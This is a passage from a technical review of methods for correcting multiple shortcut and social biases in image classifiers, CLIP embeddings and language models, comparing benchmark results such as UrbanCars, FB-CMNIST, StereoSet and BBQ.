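Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no attribute labels, but the developer must know the types of shortcut and have an augmentation for each one.

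The augmentations can work against each other. On ImageNet, images with a new texture or background can still show the original watermark, so the watermark would still help an output layer trained on all the edited images together to predict the label. The same problem arises if only one attribute is changed in each image. Suppose the background and the object each match the label in 95% of images, and a developer randomises the background in half of the images and the object in the other half. Each attribute would still match the label in 72.5% of images.

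LLE therefore trains a separate output layer for each augmentation, all on one shared set of features. An extra classifier estimates which augmentation a new image most resembles, and LLE weights the layers' scores by these estimates. Li and colleagues found that this narrowed all three gaps on UrbanCars.

The linear model helps explain why. In the face example, the cheekbones have a salience of 2.20, and gender and age have 2.94 each. Suppose one layer ignores gender, another ignores age, and the ensemble averages their scores. In GC the margins are −0.74 and 5.14, so the average is 2.20 and the prediction is right, as it is in CG. The average is right in three of the four groups, while either layer alone would be right in only two.

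In CC, however, both margins are −0.74, so the ensemble fails there, as plain training does. An average of two such layers succeeds in CC only if the core feature is stronger than the average shortcut. If the edits are compatible, randomising both attributes in the same image is better, because it removes both shortcuts. Alavi trained on such combined edits.

### Supplying the shortcuts during training

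BAdd, short for bias addition, gives the classifier information about a bias attribute during training instead of hiding it. A separate network learns to recognise the attribute, and the classifier receives that network's features along with those of the main network. Since the classifier already has the shortcut, the main network gains little by learning it too. After training, the developer removes the added features.

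In the linear model, the best score on training data is the sum of a core term and a term for each shortcut. If the added features supply the shortcut terms, the main network only has to supply the core term. But the training loss depends only on the total, so the model would fit the data equally well if the main network supplied half of each shortcut term and the added features supplied the other half. The main network would then still use the shortcuts after the added features were removed.

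*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) presents GMBM (generalized multi-bias mitigation), a two-stage method intended to remove the remaining bias. It needs labels for every attribute.

In the first stage, a separate encoder learns to predict each attribute. Let h be the main network's features for an image and b_j the features from the encoder for attribute j. The classifier receives

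$$h' = h + \sum_j a_j b_j$$

where the weights a_j add up to 1 and are larger for encoders whose features point in a similar direction to h.

The second stage trains the main network briefly without the added features. It takes the part of each b_j that is perpendicular to h,

$$r_j = b_j - \frac{h \cdot b_j}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, h$$

and adds a penalty to the usual loss ℓ:

$$0.01 \sum_j \left(\nabla_h \ell \cdot r_j\right)^2$$

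The penalty is large when moving the features slightly along r_j would change the loss. It only discourages reliance on the known shortcuts, though Dwivedi and colleagues describe the outcome as provable invariance to them. The penalty is also weak where the network already assigns a high probability to the correct label, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero there. This includes most aligned images, whether or not the network uses the shortcut to classify them.

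The clearest results come from FB-CMNIST, a digit dataset in which both the digit's colour and the background colour are correlated with the label. The rows show how often the digit and the background each had their usual colour for the label in training.

| Images with the usual colour | Plain training | FairKL, a single-bias method | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5 | 87.6 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
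| 95% | 57.9 | 61.6 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| 99% | 25.5 | 42.0 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

Both methods far outperform plain training. GMBM's lead over BAdd grows from 0.5 to 5.1 points as the correlation strengthens, although the paper gives no error bars.

The tests on photographs provide less evidence about correcting several shortcuts at once. Dwivedi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise gender in CelebA, with lipstick and heavy makeup as bias attributes, but reported results for each attribute separately. GMBM scored 94.5% on images where lipstick conflicted with its usual link to gender and 92.0% on images where makeup did, compared with 89.1% and 84.7% for plain training. Its accuracy may have been lower on images where both conflicted. On COCO images with conflicting kitchen objects, the results table lists GMBM at 83.35%, just above BAdd's 83.05%, but the text gives 82.35%, which would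 put GMBM below BAdd.

On FB-CMNIST, GMBM also scored worse than plain training on the bias amplification measure of Zhao and colleagues (26.7 against 14.5 at the strongest correlation). This probably reflects the measure more than the model. The measure compares test predictions with associations in the training data, so accurate predictions on a less biased test set look like a change in bias. Dwivedi and colleagues propose scaled bias amplification, which compares predictions with the true test labels instead. GMBM scored better than plain training on this measure (0.32 against 1.07). Its weights depend on the number of test images, so scores on different datasets are not comparable. It can also rank models differently from accuracy. On CelebA, BAdd scored worse than plain training (1.39 against 0.37) even though it was more accurate on conflicting images.

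### Running the methods in one framework

Differences in code and evaluation make results like these hard to compare. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) provides a common framework with 12 methods and seven datasets. Five of the methods, including BAdd, GroupDRO and DI, need attribute labels, while the other seven, including LfF, JTT and DebiAN, do not.

The framework also includes Bias Balance, which is closely related to BAdd. During training, it adds a term to the scores based on how the attribute and the label occur together in the data, rather than learning the shortcut's contribution with a second network. MAVias is for developers who have no list of shortcuts. It uses large pretrained models to tag each image with short descriptions and classify which tags are irrelevant to the label, then trains the classifier to rely less on those tags.

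A shared framework removes many accidental differences between methods, but the developer still has to choose what to measure. VB-Mitigator keeps the version of a model that scores best on one chosen measure, so that measure should cover every attribute.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a less biased part of an already trained network. Their method, BISE (bias-invariant subnetwork extraction), leaves the trained parameters unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to switch off.

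Each neuron has an on-off switch, controlled by a number that training can adjust. An extra classifier tries to recover the bias attribute from the features that remain. The switches then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_r + \gamma\, I(\hat{b}, b)$$

where 𝓛_r is the classification loss with small groups given more weight, and I measures how much the extra classifier's guess b̂ reveals about the true attribute b. With two classes and 95% of the images aligned, each conflicting image has 19 times the weight of an aligned one. The extra classifier keeps training alongside the switches, because a poorly trained one would make the features look less biased than they are.

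The subnetworks were competitive with other debiasing methods without further training, and more accurate after some fine-tuning.

BISE needs attribute labels and is formulated for only one bias attribute. A developer could treat each combination of gender and age as one value of a single attribute, but the 150 CC images in MultiCelebA would then carry a quarter of the total weight. BISE also cannot add a core feature that the network never learned, because it only switches neurons off. In Alavi's tests on cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, retraining only the last layer of a biased network gave 19.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network on edited images. Pruning changes more than the last layer, but it also depends on features the network has already learned.

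### PEEL: finding and testing edits

Alavi developed PEEL (propose, edit, evaluate, learn) in 2026 for developers who can edit images but have no attribute labels. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier without debiasing. List candidate edits, such as replacing the background, and some harmless ones for comparison, such as a horizontal flip.
2. Apply the candidates to held-out images, and use a validator to reject edits that seem to have changed the core feature.
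3. Measure how much each candidate changes the classifier's score, or logit, on average. Keep the candidates that change it significantly more than the most disruptive harmless edit does.
4. Audit a random sample of accepted edits of each remaining type. Drop the type if its true error rate could plausibly be above 15%.
5. Retrain the classifier on images with the remaining edits applied at random, keeping the original labels.
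6. Repeat from step 2 with the new classifier until no new edit passes.

On UrbanCars, the candidates were exact swaps of the background, the object and the car. All three passed the test in step 3, including the car swap, because even a good classifier responds to a change of car. The audit then rejected the car swap because it changes the correct label. After retraining, the share of predictions changed by a background swap fell from 22.9% to 1.0%, and the share changed by an object swap fell from 18.0% to 0.3%.

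The table gives averages over three runs from the same study. Worst-group accuracy is over eight groups, and the joint-unbiased accuracies are calculated from the published gaps.

| Method | What the developer supplies | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Joint-unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nothing extra | 98.5 | 20.0 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Labels for both attributes, on training and validation images | 95.0 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
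| DFR | Labels for both attributes, on validation images | 94.2 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| PEEL, last layer only | Exact edits | 94.6 | 89.1 | 92.8 |
| PEEL | Exact edits | 97.3 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| PEEL, generated edits | An image editor and several language and vision models | – | 72.0 | – |

PEEL with exact edits beat both label-based methods by a wide margin, but it had much better information. Its edits are the operations that created the benchmark's shortcuts, so it could produce as many images with a conflicting background and object as it needed, while GroupDRO had only about 20 to learn from.

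This advantage grows with the number of shortcuts, because the rarest combinations soon disappear from the data. On the cats and dogs data with four shortcuts, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% for PEEL, 43.6% for DFR and 34.4% for GroupDRO.

### Why generated edits did worse

A second version, mistake-driven PEEL, does not need a list of candidates. It compares images that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies most confidently. Vision and language models describe the differences and turn them into suggested edits, such as "remove the rural landscape". Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was again 94.1% when a language model could match these suggestions to the exact edits, but it averaged 72.0% over three complete runs (64.8% to 76.8%) when an image editor had to carry out the suggestions.

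The editor altered the car in none of the 2,654 accepted test edits, but it changed the background from urban to country or the reverse in only 28–43% of them. It changed the type of object in about 70%, because repainting the background often painted over the object too.

The method therefore corrected the object shortcut more thoroughly than the background shortcut, and reducing one again worsened the other. In the first complete run, the object gap narrowed from −10.1 to −2.8 points, while the background gap widened from −8.3 to −12.1. Since in-distribution accuracy changed by no more than about a point, accuracy with only the background conflicting must have fallen by roughly three to five points. Developers who use generated edits should measure how often the edits change each attribute and whether they preserve the core feature.

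### How wrongly accepted edits undo the gain

An edit that damages the core feature does a different kind of harm, because it can strengthen another shortcut. Suppose an editor turns a sedan into a truck while replacing the background, and the validator accepts the result. The label is still "urban", so the vehicle now indicates the wrong class. If the developer hasn't corrected for the object, the fire hydrant beside the vehicle still indicates the right one. Each such image trains the classifier to rely on the hydrant over the vehicle.

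This explains the 30-point loss on Alavi's bird photographs when 5% of the edits were faulty and only the background had been corrected. On test images with the bird swapped for one of the other type, the share that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%, so the network had in effect switched to using the watermark.

In an extreme case, a single faulty edit can reduce worst-group accuracy to zero. This happened in a simulation where the core feature and the uncorrected shortcut both always matched the label in the original training data. Accuracy fell to zero as soon as the classifier had fitted one faulty edit among 1,000 examples. In the faulty example, the shortcut matches the assigned label but the core feature does not. A worst-group example with the opposite label has the same core feature and shortcut, so a classifier that fits the faulty example must get the worst-group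 example wrong. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to faulty edits, because the classifier no longer had to fit every example.

PEEL's usual training also penalises the classifier for treating an image and its edited copy differently. That penalty makes faulty edits more harmful, because it trains the classifier to ignore changes in the core feature. With both shortcuts corrected and 10% of the bird edits faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

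The audit limits such errors, but 50 edits are too few for much confidence. If all 50 are sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, and 5% was enough to cause the 30-point loss described above. It takes 99 edits without an error to show that the rate is below 3%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

An automatic validator alone is not a safe substitute. When Alavi used an editor that did not protect the car, 81% of the edits the validator accepted had altered the car. In the main PEEL experiments, the audit used ground-truth information about each edit, which a developer with ordinary photographs would not have.

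PEEL also calculates an upper limit on the classifier's error rate after an edit. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the limit is

$$\text{error on ordinary images} + \max_t \frac{F_t}{1-\delta_t}$$

where F_t is the share of predictions that edit type t changes, and δ_t is the highest plausible share of faulty edits. With 2% ordinary error, a flip rate of 1% and a δ of 5.8%, the limit is about 3.1%. It covers edits made one at a time, so it is no guarantee for images where two attributes conflict, and it does not cover shortcuts missing from the list of edits. It also assumes that the validator doesn't accept some kinds of image more readily than others.

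### Choosing a method

The scores above do not give an overall ranking. In CC on UrbanCars, the method of Kim and colleagues scored 87.6% in 2024, and Alavi's gaps imply 97.8% for PEEL in 2026. GroupDRO also scored higher in the later comparison, at 84.3% compared with 75.2% in the earlier one, so differences in the images and settings could account for much of the ten-point gap between the two methods. PEEL's 94.1% is not comparable with the 87.6% because it is the lowest accuracy in eight groups, while the 87.6% is the average over both classes in CC.

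Scores on the two digit benchmarks, FB-CMNIST and Multi-Color MNIST, are not comparable, because the planted colours differ. Alavi did not run LLE, BAdd, GMBM or the multi-objective method, and Dwivedi and colleagues did not run the multi-objective method.

When nothing is known about the shortcuts, training data alone is not enough to determine which features to remove. Suppose that two features both predict the label. On images where they disagree, the correct label follows whichever one is the core feature, so it flips if the other feature is core instead. Alavi proves that a classifier's accuracy on those images if the first feature is core and its accuracy if the second is core always add up to 100%. A person or another model therefore has to identify which feature defines the label.

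| What the developer has | What to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for every attribute on all training images | The multi-objective method, with upweighting and LISA as baselines | Too few images that conflict on every attribute |
| Labels for every attribute on a small held-out set | DFR, retrained on equal numbers from each group | The trained network may lack a good core feature |
| Labels for only some attributes | Label a test set for the others, then correct the most salient shortcut | Lower accuracy where an unlabelled attribute is conflicting |
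| Known types of shortcut, with reliable edits | PEEL, changing all the attributes in the same image; LLE if the edits are incompatible | Edits that damage the core feature |
| Known types of shortcut, with generated edits only | The same procedure, after measuring how often each edit works | One shortcut corrected more thoroughly than another |
| No known shortcuts | Mistake-driven PEEL or MAVias to suggest candidates, then a labelled test set to check them | A missed shortcut, or a core feature mistaken for one |

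## Debiasing frozen image models and language models

Developers often use a large pretrained model such as CLIP as a *frozen encoder*. They leave its parameters unchanged, convert each image to a vector called an *embedding*, and train only a small classifier on these vectors. Debiasing then has to work on the embeddings, usually by removing the directions that encode a bias attribute. In a 2026 test with two bias attributes, removing these directions made the classifier perform worse than it did without debiasing.

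### Projecting out a bias direction

Suppose embeddings move along the direction v when the background changes from country to urban. To remove the background from an embedding h, subtract its component along v:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

To remove several directions at once, make them the columns of a matrix A and multiply each embedding by

$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

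The result has no component along any of the directions or any combination of them.

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a developer can get these directions from written descriptions instead of labelled images. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) built the columns of A from descriptions of the unwanted attribute. *SANER* (2024) points out that the projection also removes the attribute from text that mentions it deliberately, such as "a photo of a female doctor".

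In a two-dimensional example, the background direction is (1, 0) and the object direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Each embedding combines the two directions, adding each one if its attribute is urban and subtracting it if its attribute is country.

| Background | Object | Embedding | After removing the background direction |
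|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Urban | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Urban | Country | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Country | Urban | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Country | Country | (−1.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

The background no longer affects the embedding, but the sign of the second coordinate still reveals the object. The projection shortened the object's direction from 1 to 0.8. The object's direction would have kept its full length if it had been perpendicular to the background's, so overlap between the two directions weakens the second shortcut. A classifier trained on the projected embeddings can still use the object as easily as before by applying a larger weight.

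Removing both directions erases everything in this plane, including any part of the core feature that lies in it. If the direction for the car's type were (0.6, 0, 0.8), with the third coordinate outside the plane, only the 0.8 component would remain.

### How a projection can remove the core feature

The risk is greater when a developer estimates the bias direction from biased training images. In UrbanCars, the background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of training images. If an embedding is the sum of a car, a background and an object component, the average difference between images with urban and country backgrounds is proportional to

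$$v_{\text{background}} + 0.9\, v_{\text{car}} + 0.81\, v_{\text{object}}$$

This direction encodes the car almost as strongly as the background. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem for directions from a classifier trained to recognise the spurious attribute. Written descriptions can vary the car and background independently, which avoids this source of mixing, but CLIP's directions for the two may still overlap.

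Erasing every trace of an attribute can do even more damage. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which a verb's dictionary form reveals whether it is singular or plural. In this example, the only projection that completely hides grammatical number also removes the information about which verb it is.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a more selective projection called SPLICE. Write Σ_xz for the covariance between the embeddings and the unwanted attribute, and Σ_xy for the covariance between the embeddings and the label. SPLICE makes the smallest change to the embeddings that satisfies

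$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The first condition stops any linear classifier from predicting the attribute, and the second preserves the embeddings' covariance with the label. In UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, part of that covariance comes from the object, so a developer who removed only the background this way would also preserve the object shortcut.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that the choice of projection often doesn't affect the predictions. If a developer refits a linear classifier without penalising large weights, all projections that remove the same directions give the same result. SPLICE can therefore help only if the classifier is refitted with such a penalty or not refitted at all.

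### CLIP embeddings on UrbanCars

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several methods on UrbanCars with a frozen CLIP encoder. They trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings and a separate one on each method's embeddings.

The main method they examined was *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to suggest likely shortcuts from the class names and write scene descriptions that combine each class with each shortcut. PRISM then learns a projection that brings descriptions of the same class together and keeps descriptions of different classes apart when they share a shortcut. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, uses the formula for P above. RoboShot also takes its directions from a language model's suggestions, while FairerCLIP needs a developer to name the attribute.

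In the table, "true" means the researchers gave the method the two real attributes. The last three columns give the lowest accuracy in either class.

| Method | Source of the attributes | Overall accuracy | Background conflicting | Object conflicting | Both conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | None | 81.2 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | Language model | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
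| PRISM | True | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 73.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini | True | 76.6 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 21.0 |
| RoboShot | Language model | 72.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 8.1 |
| FairerCLIP | Developer | 50.8 | 9.7 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Pair-based method | None | 90.6 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

The supplement gives the plain classifier's overall accuracy as 83.9% instead of 81.2%. The figures in the other columns are the same, and the difference doesn't affect the ranking.

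The scores in the last column are multiples of 1/62, which suggests 62 test images per group. The plain classifier was right on 24 of the 62, PRISM on 2, and PRISM with the true attributes on 11. The drop from 24 to 2 is much too large to be chance. The shortfalls with the true attributes are less certain, because sampling error on the plain classifier's score alone is about six points.

The values in the two single-attribute columns are multiples of 1/124, so they seem to include images where the other attribute conflicts too. If so, the plain classifier correctly classified at least 61 of 62 images in its weaker class when only the background conflicted, and at least 57 of 62 when only the object did. It failed mainly when both conflicted, which fits the margin rule. With PRISM, accuracy in at least one class was at most 61% when only the background conflicted, and at most 63% when only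 the object did.

### Why PRISM may have failed

Supplying the true attributes improved both PRISM and PRISM-mini, so the problem was partly that the language model had suggested the wrong shortcuts. It may have missed the objects in UrbanCars, because the dataset's designers pasted them in. But even then neither method matched the plain classifier, so there must be another cause.

Mertia and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions for the background and the object, after taking out the component they share with the class. Their explanation is that removing one direction leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier then relies on that remainder. They did not test this, and there are three reasons to doubt it:

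- Overlap reduces what remains of the second direction, as in the two-dimensional example.
- PRISM-mini removes all the named directions together, so with the true attributes nothing should remain along either one.
- Correcting one shortcut should raise accuracy where both attributes conflict, as it did in the 2023 tests on UrbanCars with labels for one attribute. Here it fell.

Some bias may still remain if the written descriptions don't capture how CLIP encodes the attributes in images. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* warned that a few prompts may not fully describe an attribute, and in some of its tests a plain projection did not improve performance.

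The researchers also suggest that the projection removes information about the class. This fits the results better, because a weaker core feature would lower accuracy overall and do the most harm where both shortcuts mislead. CLIP's embeddings also contained little class information to begin with. Two images of the same class with the same type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average fell to 0.589 when only the background differed and to 0.584 when only the class differed, so the car's type affected the embedding only slightly more than the background did.

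The study did not directly measure the loss of class information. A developer could measure it by training a linear classifier on projected embeddings from a balanced set of images. Low accuracy would mean that the projection had damaged the core feature, while high accuracy would mean that the feature was still available and the classifier trained on biased data had relied on shortcuts instead.

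This kind of failure can occur with only one shortcut. Mertia and colleagues also ran seven single-shortcut tests on images of birds, faces and actions. With a linear classifier, PRISM-mini and RoboShot both had lower worst-group accuracy than no debiasing in all seven. PRISM had higher worst-group accuracy than no debiasing in six, so its failure on UrbanCars may be due more to the second shortcut.

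The choice of baseline also matters. Molahasani and colleagues designed PRISM for classification without training images, in which CLIP picks the class description closest to the image. In this setting, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0% without debiasing and 30.7% after PRISM with the true attributes. The baseline was weak, because CLIP's overall accuracy without debiasing was exactly 50%, the same as always choosing one class. A developer with labelled training images should compare a debiasing method with the plain linear classifier.

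### Learning from pairs of similar images

Mertia and colleagues proposed a method that needs class labels but no attribute labels or text. It searches for pairs of training images from different classes that have very similar embeddings. If the encoder gives an urban car and a country car similar embeddings, the two images probably share a background or an object.

In UrbanCars, two random images from different classes share the type of background only if exactly one of them has a background that conflicts with its class, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. The same is true of the object. Among all 16 million such pairs, 18.1% shared at least one of these shortcuts and 0.9% shared both. Among the 986 most similar pairs, which the method selected, 94.8% shared at least one and 47.6% shared both.

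The method then learns a matrix W that transforms every embedding. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity of images i and j after the transformation, 𝒫 the set of similar pairs from different classes, and 𝒬 a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \max(0,\, s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}} \max(0,\, m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij})$$

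The first term pushes similar images from different classes apart until their similarity falls to m_push. The second pulls dissimilar images from the same class together until their similarity reaches m_pull. The method then trains a linear classifier on the new embeddings.

Accuracy in the worst jointly conflicting group rose from 38.7% to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three runs. Both terms were necessary. In single runs, the method scored 83.9% with both, 48.4% with only the first and 6.5% with only the second.

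When the two images in a selected pair share both the background and the object, only the car distinguishes their classes, so the pair trains the classifier to use the car. But 35.2% of the selected pairs shared only the background. In nearly all of those, both objects match their cars, so W could separate the images by object and strengthen that shortcut. The good result suggests that the pairs sharing both shortcuts, together with the second term, outweighed this effect.

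The method also depends on conflicting images in the training set, because every pair that shares a shortcut includes one. On the face dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.0% to 95.9% as the share of conflicting images grew from 0.5% to 5%.

Changing the encoder helped almost as much as debiasing. Without any debiasing, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 62.9% with SigLIP, another image and text model, and 80.7% with DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The pair-based method raised these to 87.1% and 83.9%. The gain for DINOv3 is two images out of 62 in a single run. Trying several encoders with a plain linear classifier is therefore a sensible step before debiasing.

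### Several biases in one language example

Language models can also rely on several shortcuts at once. *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 12,000 examples to test this. Each example has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three answers are equally common.

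Every example contains five features that make models more likely to answer "entailment":

- The second sentence is shorter than the first.
- The two sentences share most of their words.
- They are similar in meaning.
- One contains a speculative word such as "might".
- The first mentions an occupation associated with men, and the second uses "he".

In one example, the first sentence describes a judge named Emerson considering the details of an art exhibit. The second states that "he" could consider them. The correct answer is "neutral" because Emerson is a unisex name and the first sentence does not give a gender. Many readers would assume that "he" means Emerson, so some of the models' errors on neutral examples may reflect ordinary reading habits.

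The table shows accuracy when the prompt contains no example questions. HANS is an older dataset with one controlled bias in each example. The existing methods adjust the model's answer probabilities, its prompt or its internal components.

| Model | HANS, no debiasing | Five biases, no debiasing | Five biases, existing methods | Five biases, CMBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 83.8 | 49.1 | 54.7–57.8 | 58.9 |
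| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4 | 38.0 | 44.8–48.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.4 | 40.8 | 44.2–47.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 34.2 | 36.6–40.3 | 54.8 |

Every method scored higher than the undebiased model, but none reached 60% in this test. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

CMBE, the researchers' own method, measures how much each bias shifts the model's answers. For each bias, it collects examples that contain the bias, with equal numbers of each correct answer, averages the model's answer probabilities, and subtracts one third from each average. For a new example, it subtracts a weighted sum of the shifts for all the biases present. The table shows results for a version that corrected four of the five biases. Correcting only three gave lower accuracy on the benchmark for all four models.

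These gains do not show that correcting one bias is safe when others remain, because all five biases in the benchmark favour the same answer. They all help on entailment examples and mislead on the rest. The benchmark has nothing like GC or CG, where one shortcut offsets another, so removing it can cause new errors. Sun and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*.

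### Side effects across social categories

Other studies of language models correct one social bias and measure the effect on others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of the 160 experiments, they targeted one category of bias (gender, profession, religion or race) and measured all four.

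Two of the techniques use projection. The researchers took pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is", found the main direction in which the model's internal vectors for the paired phrases differed, and subtracted it. *Logit steering* does this at the second-to-last layer and *activation patching* at the last five layers. *Prompt debiasing* instructs the model to avoid stereotypes. *BiasEdit*, unrelated to the image-editing method of the same name, changes a small part of the model's parameters.

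The study used StereoSet, which gives a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible next sentences: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one relevant sentence to the irrelevant one. A combined score, ICAT, runs from 0 to 100:

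$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

StereoSet measures a preference for stereotypes. It has no correct labels and no conflicting groups, so it cannot measure accuracy on inputs where a correlation no longer holds. A side effect on StereoSet is related to a conflict between bias attributes, but it shows a change in preference rather than a loss of accuracy.

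The combined score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of experiments and worsened significantly for the other categories in 31.5% of measurements (about 151 of 480). These figures don't show whether harm was more common than benefit overall, because the first counts only improvements and the second only losses.

Average changes were small. Targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points. Targeting race lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20. The two profession results were statistically significant on their own, but neither would be after a standard correction for testing all 16 combinations of target and measured category. When another category was the target, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest losses, followed by gender. These two categories also had the fewest examples, 78 for religion and 242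 for gender, so one religion example changes the religion score by 1.3 points.

The combined score can fall without any increase in stereotyping. If LMS is 90 and SS is 60, the combined score is 72. If LMS falls to 86 and SS stays the same, the combined score drops by 3.2 points to 68.8, which is about the average loss for profession. LMS fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost more.

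The techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score in the targeted category in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlapping representations of the categories, but they did not measure the overlap. Many of the side effects may come from general damage to the model rather than from successfully removing one bias.

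### Follow-up studies in 2026

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) instead measured accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions give enough information to identify the right person. The rest are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

The researchers trained three models from 2023 and 2024 on gender questions only, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Overall accuracy then rose for every social attribute, including those that the training had not targeted. But results for physical appearance depended on the type of question:

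| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Enough information, before | Enough information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 |

The models may have become more likely to name a person when asked about appearance, which would raise accuracy on one type of question and lower it on the other. Accuracy does not show whether the new errors followed stereotypes. For most other attributes, accuracy rose on both types of question, although Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability.

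Mistral gave no valid answer to 31 of the 788 ambiguous appearance questions before training, and the published accuracies exclude such questions. Counting them as errors would reduce its accuracy loss from 11.0 points to about 7.6. The results for Qwen include a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible, so the significance of its small changes is uncertain.

Other studies also report harmful side effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) found that removing certain internal features from a model increased overall bias in tasks about education. *When Debiasing Backfires* (2026) found that debiasing methods that change the data before training had side effects, which standard benchmarks often missed.

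Correcting some biases can also reduce others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) corrected only gender and race biases, but scores also improved for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The tests included small, older models such as BERT and used CrowS-Pairs, which, like StereoSet, measures preference for stereotypes. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) taught three models procedures based on psychological research into reducing prejudice. Bias also fell in categories that the training examples did not cover, and the models' general reasoning did not suffer.

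*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) added a fairness term to the training of diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. Average bias fell across 11 social categories, although the most biased categories generally remained the most biased. Because the term applied to all the categories at once, this result does not show what happens when a developer corrects only one.

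A developer who debiases a language model should therefore report results for each category separately, and report stereotype scores separately from measures of general ability. If the model will be used as a classifier, the developer should also test it on a dataset that has correct labels and includes examples in which one bias attribute is aligned with the label and another conflicts with it.
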